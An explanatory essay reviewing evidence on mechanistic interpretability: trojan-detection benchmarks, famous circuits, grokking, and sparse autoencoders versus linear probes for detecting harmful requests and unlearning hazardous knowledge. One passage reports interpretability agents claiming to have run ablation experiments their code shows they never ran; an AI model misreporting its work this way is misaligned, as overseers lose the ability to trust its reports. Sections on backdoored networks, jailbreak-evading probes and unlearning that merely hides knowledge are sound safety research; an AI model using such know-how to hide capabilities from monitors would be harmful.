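| Patch | A smiley face turns any image into a "bullfrog" | 92–98% | Yes |
| Style | A jelly-bean texture turns a piggy bank into a "ruler" | 82–100% | No |
| Natural object | A fork turns any image into a "cicada" | 31–43% | Yes |

The easier task, marking the patch in images that already contained one, was used to test saliency tools. The researchers compared 16 of them with an edge detector, measuring how closely each map matched the patch's true position. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five others did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Casper told Filan that even a success here would mean little to an engineer, because anyone who already has images that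 show the fault can look at them.

Nine other tools had to work without any such images. Most generated pictures that pushed the network towards the trojan's target category, in the hope that the trigger would appear. For each tool, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people averaged no more than 50% correct with any single tool. They did best when shown the pictures from all nine tools together, though not by a statistically significant margin.

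One version of feature visualisation, applied to the output neuron for the target category, was among the best tools, while another showed no convincing success. Visualising neurons inside the network helped less than visualising the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest this is because groups of neurons usually detect a trigger together, and single neurons also respond to many unrelated things. The other leading tools came from research on fooling networks.

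People interpreted the pictures in this benchmark more accurately than CLIP, a model that matches images with text. But nobody searched for the trojans without the tools, so the best scores show that some tools were useful, not that they were competitive with other ways of searching. The researchers also caution that real faults may be much harder to find, since networks tend to learn planted trojans unusually strongly.

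A follow-up contest produced better results. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that a new method beat the previous best score of 49%. Entrants also had to find four more trojans whose triggers were secret, and two of the five entries identified all four. One of these, TextCAVs, translated a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's internal activations and measured how sensitive the target category's score was to that direction. Both successful entries compared the faulty network with a clean one, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault may not have.

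### Do these failures count against mechanistic interpretability?

Defenders can object that saliency maps were never mechanistic, so their failure is not evidence about whether circuits or features are real. This is right under the narrow definition, and it removes one item from Hendrycks and Hiscott's list.

It also covers most of the trojan benchmark. Casper told Filan that the benchmark didn't test reverse engineering, and that mechanistic work might catch faults that the benchmark's tools would miss. His example, which he took from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, was a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of one enormous number. Someone might find the part of the network that checks for those factors, even though nobody could realistically find them by trying inputs.

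Feature visualisation and neuron labels are harder to exclude. Olah's group relied on feature visualisations in its studies of circuits. If the "wheel" neuron in a car-detecting circuit responds to something else, the explanation of the circuit is wrong even if every connection in it is real. The BERT result is the most relevant to current work, because people and language models still label the features of sparse autoencoders by reading the text that activates them most. Labels based on one narrow collection of text are open to the same illusion.

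Critics can also concede the point about saliency maps and argue that researchers still make the same mistake of accepting convincing explanations without comparing them with those from an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), which applied Adebayo's idea to sparse autoencoders, provides the best evidence for this.

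Researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A separate language model described each feature the autoencoders found, then used the description to predict which words would activate it. The accuracy of these predictions is a common measure of how interpretable features are. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

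The features differed in quality. Those from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, whereas those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as abstract concepts would. The score is therefore not proof that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, but the result doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

Anthropic had already run this check in 2023, when it compared its one-layer model with a random one and found a clear difference. Heap and colleagues also saw relatively low scores for random versions of small models such as Pythia-70m. The gap between trained and random models narrowed in larger models, so the results from small networks were falsely reassuring about bigger ones.

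Circuits have a different weakness. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by disabling or altering components and seeing whether the behaviour changes, which is a stronger test than looking at pictures. But Méloux and colleagues point out that large networks often have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. If a researcher disables one, another may compensate, which can make an important component look irrelevant. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have also found many incompatible circuits that explain the same behaviour. Comparing the trained network with a random one can't determine which circuit is correct, so researchers would need more targeted experiments on the trained network.

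Claims that a method produces illusions also need checking. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that a family of methods that swap part of a network's activations between two inputs could produce illusory explanations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the definition of "illusion" was so broad that it included intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. They still credited the criticism with moving the field forward.

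## Has the field studied only easy cases?

A correct explanation of a circuit may reveal little about dangerous behaviour. Critics suspect that researchers pick the behaviours that are easiest to explain. If so, their successes are weak evidence of how well the same methods would work on deception in a large model.

Casper based his toy-task criticism on examples that included neurons that detect curves, induction heads, a circuit that picks the right name to end a sentence, and a tiny network that does arithmetic. He found the explanations fairly compelling, but thought the hypotheses were easy to guess and that none of the tasks seemed especially important for safety. Selective publication could also make the field look more successful than it is. If researchers tried to explain ten behaviours and published only the two they managed to explain, readers would see a success rate of 100% instead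 of 20%.

### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence-ending circuit is the field's standard example. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, a language model with about 117 million parameters. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers chose this task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm":

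1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The test sentences came from 15 templates filled in with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

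To find the circuit, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one attention head's output with the output it gives when the sentence contains three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect only the part of the model they were studying, and measured how far the score gap fell. Three main groups of heads matched the steps of the algorithm:

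- **Duplicate token heads** respond at the second "John" and signal that the name has appeared before.
- **S-inhibition heads** (the S stands for "subject") carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the next group's attention away from John.
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. When the researchers replaced the other heads' activity with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the score gap.

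But that figure doesn't show that the explanation is complete. A smaller circuit, which left out several groups of heads, matched the full model at least as closely. When the researchers switched off all the name movers, the gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They then looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst sets they found produced a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original gap. The researchers also didn't explain the model's neuron layers, although the model couldn't do the task without them.

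The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

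Casper replied with a prompt that the algorithm gets wrong. In it, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the prompt ends "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to". Bob and Charlie both appear twice, so step 2 removes them and step 3 outputs "Alice". The right answer is "Charlie", which GPT-2 small gave when Casper tried the prompt.

Wang and colleagues defined their task by the templates, so this doesn't refute their circuit. It shows that the circuit explains how the model handles a narrow family of sentences, and that the model's broader ability to identify indirect objects involves something else. An auditor would have the same problem with an explanation of a model's honesty that held only for the questions used to find it.

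Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is one word, the templates are easy to vary, GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong, and there are earlier findings to compare with. These are good reasons for choosing a test case, but none relates to safety.

### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanation is of a much simpler network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the design behind language models) to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers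 call this delayed jump "grokking".

The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. It represents each number as an angle, using sines and cosines, and combines the angles for a and b with a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where wₖ = 2πk/113

For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. A single frequency k is not enough, because some wrong answers give a cosine very close to 1. The network mainly uses five frequencies. Assuming all five have equal weight, the table shows how they separate the right answer to 100 + 20 from a wrong one.

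| Frequency k | Cosine for c = 7 (right) | Cosine for c = 15 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

When the researchers kept only these five frequencies in the network's output, its error fell by 70%. When they instead removed the directions that carry the five frequencies, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. These tests cover the network's whole task, unlike the tests of the indirect-object circuit.

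The result also weakens part of Casper's complaint, because the researchers weren't just confirming an obvious guess. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network instead uses cosines, which the researchers worked out only after noticing surprising periodic patterns inside it.

Nanda and colleagues checked how well the five frequencies worked at earlier points in training and found that the circuit had formed gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. This timing matters for safety because a similar measure in a large model might warn developers that a dangerous ability was developing. But Nanda's team needed the finished algorithm to build their measure, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues reported that researchers still typically derive such measures after training has ended, and that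 the most complete demonstration still comes from grokking.

Even a complete explanation of one network may not apply to another. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms in transformers trained on modular addition. They named one "Clock", because it resembles reading a clock, and the other "Pizza".

### Subnetworks that nobody trained

Casper's warning that a search may create the circuit it seems to find is based on an experiment. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) filled an image classifier with random weights and never changed them. Instead, they gave each weight a score, kept the 30% with the highest scores in each layer, and adjusted the scores to improve accuracy.

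The best subnetwork found in the network Wide ResNet-50 classified 73.3% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. A smaller network, ResNet-34, reached the same accuracy after ordinary training. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) got similar results in machine translation. Their subnetwork, using a trained layer to represent words, achieved 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one test.

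This is possible because a network contains so many subnetworks. There are 252 ways to keep 5 of 10 connections, but about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 of 100. In a network with millions of connections, some subnetwork is likely to do almost any task.

Casper asked whether this could explain the indirect-object result, but it probably explains little of that result. Wang and colleagues traced the effects of 144 heads, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues optimised a choice among millions of weights. Wang and colleagues also tested individual heads and found that the three name movers copied names successfully more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. If the subnetwork were only a product of the search, it would give no reason to expect the whole model to fail when both names appear twice.

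The warning is more serious for automated methods that keep whichever components preserve performance on a task. Researchers need to compare these methods' results on trained and untrained networks, as they have done for sparse autoencoders.

### A test on a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, they studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D.

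Smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't do this. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the largest version did so 68% of the time. But the researchers narrowed the problem considerably, using six topics on which Chinchilla did well and studying only how it turned an answer into a letter, not how it arrived at the answer. Like the earlier tasks, this one suits a short algorithm.

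The methods for locating a circuit worked at this size. The researchers found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 neuron layers) that produced most of the direct effect on the answer. Copying the activity of these components from one question into a run on another usually made the model give the first question's answer. Some of the heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. Other heads supply them with information from the text of the correct answer.

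Understanding what the heads represented was harder. For each correct letter head, the researchers compressed the signals that determine where it attends into three dimensions, without losing performance. They guessed that these dimensions encoded an item's position in a list, such as "second item". If so, changing the labels shouldn't matter, so they tested the idea by changing the format:

- Changing the punctuation between answers, or dropping the introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
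- With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The heads therefore use a mixture of list position and something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues call their explanation partial and some of their results noisy and contradictory. For example, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They studied only the last part of the circuit in depth, and they describe the manual work as "very labor intensive".

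Chinchilla's size was therefore less of an obstacle than critics might have expected. The researchers could find the relevant parts among more than 5,000 attention heads, but they couldn't describe those parts well enough to predict the effect of a small change in format. A safety auditor would need such predictions, because a dangerous model may behave differently in situations the auditor hasn't tried. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team, like Google DeepMind's, has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models fully.

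### Can agents do the work?

Defenders reply that researchers develop their methods on toy problems. Wang and colleagues compare their work to biologists' detailed study of a few species. The Chinchilla study supports them, since its main techniques came from work on smaller models. Toy models also let researchers test theories with few resources. Varma and colleagues (2023, summarised by Barez and colleagues) explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. Their theory predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that continues training on too little data loses its general solution, and their experiments confirmed it.

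Language model agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can now do much of the manual work. Tigges and colleagues used them to write descriptions of neurons, then tested how well those descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour. Experts no longer have to propose every hypothesis themselves, which removes one of Casper's main reasons for thinking the work couldn't scale.

Checking the results is now the harder part. In a talk called *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan described agents that claimed to have run experiments switching off parts of a model when their code showed they hadn't. Tan wants to automate the checking too, but said researchers don't yet have tools for judging the agents that would do it.

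Famous circuits are a bad test of interpretability agents because an agent may remember the circuit rather than discover it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 reciting the indirect-object circuit from memory, including the main groups of heads and the identifying numbers of particular heads. GPT-5 wrongly attributed the work to Anthropic, although the researchers were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

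Automation could also push the field further toward easy cases. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that agents are likely to make progress on interpretability if software can verify that progress, but that simple automation may help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives. An agent can check its explanation of how a model does modular addition against every possible sum, but nobody has a similar set of known answers for checking whether a model is scheming.

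### Are real networks easier to read than the field assumed?

Cammarata's October 2026 essay offers another response to the criticism that the field has studied only easy cases. If the neurons of large models are already readable, researchers don't need toy models to find parts they can understand. Cammarata now thinks the field misread some of its founding examples, including a circuit that he and Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

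Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. This suggests that the older design caused much of the difficulty, at least in that network.

The evidence for language models is less settled. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, but this figure depends on how much weight the audits give to weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so a stricter count would give it several jobs. Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

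An earlier attempt at OpenAI, which Cammarata started, reached a very different figure. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could explain more than half the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because in the later work Cammarata used newer models and better tools, and asked only whether a neuron has one main job. That is a weaker requirement than having a short description that predicts most of the neuron's activity.

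Even when neurons are readable, an explanation built from them may be too long to use. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token (a word or part of a word) to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

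The choice of examples also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that a main reason for interpretability was to explain and anticipate unexpected, harmful behaviour. Neurons that make sense on ordinary text might be much harder to interpret on the unusual prompts that produce such behaviour.

Readable neurons would answer the charge that researchers can only understand toy models, but they wouldn't show that this understanding is useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether it is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, neurons changed a model's behaviour about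 as well as trained methods did.

Neurons don't usually beat the standard detector when labelled examples are available, but they need neither labels nor extra training, which could matter for a fault nobody has seen before. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models that had received additional training.

They then examined models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped show how the knowledge was hidden. This case is much closer to a real safety problem than completing a sentence about Mary and John, because a developer who believes the knowledge is gone may release a model that still has it.

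## Do sparse autoencoders beat simple classifiers?

Sparse autoencoders and linear probes can both turn a model's activations into a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a user wants help with something harmful. Because researchers can score both on the same examples, this comparison is the best-measured part of the dispute over whether interpretability tools are competitive.

### Why a few features might generalise better

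An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it puts a weight on every number in the activation. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE features instead. To build one, a researcher runs the labelled examples through the SAE, picks the features whose strengths differ most between the two classes, and fits a classifier to them.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had expected sparse probes to handle unfamiliar data better. Besides the true signal, a probe can pick up noise, which more data will correct, and spurious cues, which hold throughout the original data but fail elsewhere. In an early version of their data, for example, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a dense probe could learn to treat a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless. A sparse probe restricted to one feature for harmful requests could not use the question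 mark.

This depends on the SAE having a suitable feature. Suppose a toy model has four neurons. The first represents harmful intent at strength 3, and the other three represent the topics of weapons, fraud and hacking, each at strength 4.

| Message | Activation | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request about weapons | (3, 4, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Harmless remark about weapons | (0, 4, 0, 0) | Yes |
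| Harmful request about fraud | (3, 0, 4, 0) | Yes |
| Harmless remark about fraud | (0, 0, 4, 0) | Yes |
| Harmful request about hacking | (3, 0, 0, 4) | No |

An ideal SAE would have one feature for harm and one for each topic, and would represent the weapons request with strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. But a single narrow feature for "harmful request about weapons", with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), rebuilds the same activation at a strength of only 5. SAE training penalises total strength, so it favours splitting harm into one feature per topic if the dictionary has room. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related fault, feature absorption, in which specific features activate in place of a general one.

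On average, the harmful and harmless training messages differ only in the first neuron. A dense probe based on that difference has the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), and with a cut-off of 1.5 it flags the hacking request, which scores 3. A sparse probe built on the two narrow features for weapons and fraud classifies every training message correctly, but it misses the hacking request because both features are zero there.

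An SAE can also omit a concept, leaving it in the reconstruction error. Suppose the penalty weight λ is 1 and harm has a strength of only 0.4. Representing harm exactly adds 0.4 to the loss, while omitting it adds 0.4², or 0.16, so training favours omitting it. No classifier that uses the SAE's output can then detect it, but a dense probe on the raw activation can still distinguish 0.4 from 0.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

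Smith and colleagues wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about and on which SAEs might have an edge. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model, including prompts where a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing. They made the final test deliberately different from the training data:

| | Training and ordinary tests | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
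| Harmful prompts | HarmBench, a public collection | AdvBench, another collection |
| Other prompts | Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Chat data, and prompts that only seem toxic |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role play and a string of nonsense text | Two others |
| Edits that make a harmful prompt harmless | "How many words are in this text?" and one more | Repeating the text in capitals, listing synonyms |
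| Number of examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The team scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted test set.

Probes using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Sparse probes using about 20 features fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted test, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

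The team also fitted a dense probe to the SAE's reconstructed activations to see whether the SAE was discarding useful information. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUC was 0.0018 lower on ordinary test data and 0.048 lower on the shifted test. An SAE can therefore appear almost lossless on familiar data but still lose information that matters on shifted data.

The dense probe scored 0.999 on this task, so an SAE could not have beaten it by much, and the SAE did worse. But the SAE contributed to the probe's score, because the researchers noticed the question-mark problem by looking at SAE features and then cleaned the data for both methods. They aren't sure they would have spotted the problem with linear probes alone.

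The team was also unsure why the SAEs had done worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or these SAEs may have failed to learn it. One commenter suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the labellers', and that predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test. In hindsight, the team doubted that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

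DeepMind's team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment". They called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change. Other groups had also reported failures in probing, unlearning and steering, and the few successes against proper baselines mostly came from niche settings. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they win. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

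### A test on 113 datasets

Sparse autoencoders could do badly on a single task by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising the names of basketball players to picking out front-page headlines. The paper uses Gemma 2 9B and repeats the main experiments on a Llama model.

Their main method simulates an engineer choosing among several tools. The engineer tries five standard kinds of classifier, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and measures it on a separate test set. The researchers then added sparse probes to the options and checked whether the final score went up. For noisy labels and shifted data, where validation results would be misleading, they directly compared a sparse probe with logistic regression (the usual way to fit a linear probe).

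| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; the average score fell slightly |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with a new language, altered names or harder examples | Often generalised worse than logistic regression |

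One failure on shifted data closely resembles the toy example. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and one SAE feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when the prompts were translated into French, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A person reading the feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", would not have expected this failure.

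Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE features slightly outperformed probes on raw activations at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues found a likely reason. Their own SAE probes, which read only the last token of each prompt, beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When they followed Anthropic in taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the baseline draw on the whole prompt too, using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. The researchers recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline.

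Sparse probes did well in one unusual case, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the labels were wrong, and a vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of them. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. The SAE had learned its feature without those labels, so their errors couldn't distort it. But logistic regression also flagged many of the bad labels, so an engineer wouldn't have needed an SAE to find the problem.

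The DeepMind and 113-dataset studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. But bias against SAEs is unlikely to explain their results, since DeepMind's team had put much effort into SAEs and had released a large public collection of them.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

If an SAE has features for a dangerous subject, suppressing them might make the model behave as though it had never learned the subject. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models with questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four answer options.

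Setting a feature to zero had no effect, so the researchers had to force it to a negative value whenever it became active. For example, one feature responded to text about evolution and adaptation. With that feature at zero, the model still gave the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats with over 99% probability. At about −20, it gave a wrong answer with the same confidence.

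To remove more knowledge, the researchers suppressed 10 or more features at once. This removed as much as RMU, an existing method that retrains part of the model to distort its activations on hazardous text. Suppressing the features did more damage than RMU to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to its predictions of ordinary text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve.

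In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) improved the intervention. Their method measures what share of a prompt's tokens activate any of the selected features. It suppresses those features only if the share is higher than in 95% of ordinary passages, so it does not intervene on a history question that happens to mention mutation. They tested it on one of the same models, choosing settings that kept at least 99% of the model's accuracy on unrelated questions.

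| Method | Accuracy on hazardous questions (lower is better) | Accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Farrell and colleagues' method | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Muhamed and colleagues' method | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Guessing would give 25%, so very little usable knowledge was left. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also reports success with conditional suppression. The poor results of 2024 therefore came largely from using the SAE crudely.

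But the conditional method is close to a filter. It detects whether a prompt is about the dangerous subject and, if so, disrupts the model. The knowledge stays in the weights, where anyone who can download the model can get at it. The obvious alternative is a linear probe that detects the subject and triggers a refusal, but Muhamed and colleagues didn't include one among the six methods they compared with theirs. Since probes usually beat SAEs at detection, the comparison doesn't show how much the SAE contributed.

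### When the labels can't separate two signals

All these probes were trained with labels for the concept the researchers cared about. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) studied a case where the labels fitted two concepts equally well. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Tuning on this data therefore could not show whether the classifier was using profession or gender.

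Their method, SHIFT, uses human judgement in place of the missing labels. The researchers found 67 SAE features that contributed to the classifier's decisions, read examples of text that activated each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. They switched those off and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the original data. Then they tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If the classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time.

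| Method | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained with the labels SHIFT lacked, and it beat concept bottleneck probing, which classifies texts by their similarity to a list of named concepts. Few other SAE results include both a real obstacle for ordinary probes and a comparison with another method that can work around it.

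Deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the task was easier than it looked. In a comment on Smith and colleagues' post, Marks agreed that this made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems. He still thought that almost no other technique could help when the labels are ambiguous and the unwanted signal isn't visible in particular words. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often, because developers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

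### Concepts that nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, try to reconcile these results. They argue that SAEs do poorly at detecting, steering with or removing a concept someone already knows, where better methods exist. SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts, because a probe can only detect concepts that someone has thought to label.

Their main example is a study by Movva and others of what makes people click on news headlines. The method trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the features that predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. The SAE produced more hypotheses that reached statistical significance than topic models, word counts or directly prompting a language model did, and human raters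 found its hypotheses more helpful. A similar analysis of human preference data, which companies use to train models, found that people sometimes preferred toxic responses.

Peng and colleagues also explain why a faulty feature does less harm when it is used to suggest hypotheses than when it is used as a detector. A feature that misses half the relevant headlines would be a poor detector, but it can still suggest a concept. A researcher can then label the texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE, and the labels will also reveal the headlines the feature missed.

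In the headline study, the SAE did beat the baselines, but the same five researchers wrote both the study and the position paper, and they used the SAE to find patterns in text rather than to explain what a network does. The distinction also doesn't fit every result. Conditional unlearning and SHIFT both did well, though they act on subjects that the researchers had specified or could recognise. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a linear probe can also discover unexpected cues. An SAE feature led them to notice that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. They could have found this by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what activated it most.

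Anthropic still uses SAEs mainly for discovery. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe how researchers find a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for the features active in it, and then use those features as probes on other transcripts. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, and many features concern syntax or other things unrelated to safety.

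Der and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick that turn out of ten, it was right 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, because averaging loses specific words.

### Is the fault in the idea or in the training?

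Results from 2026 suggest that current SAEs often miss the concepts they are supposed to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four leading SAE designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of their variation. But three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. A monitor for rare, dangerous behaviour would depend on the rare features, which those three designs almost entirely missed.

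The same researchers trained SAEs on real models while keeping some of the SAEs' components at or near random values. The usual scores barely changed. In sparse probing, these SAEs scored 0.69, against 0.72 for normal SAEs. Heap and colleagues had similarly found that SAEs could look interpretable even when the network they were trained on was random.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the idea of sparse features is sound but that SAEs learn the wrong dictionary. It also gives a reason why linear probes should sometimes fail. If a model represents a million concepts with 100 active at once, separating them with a linear method could take about 20,000 dimensions, more than the 4,000 or so in a typical model, while a suitable nonlinear method needs about 920.

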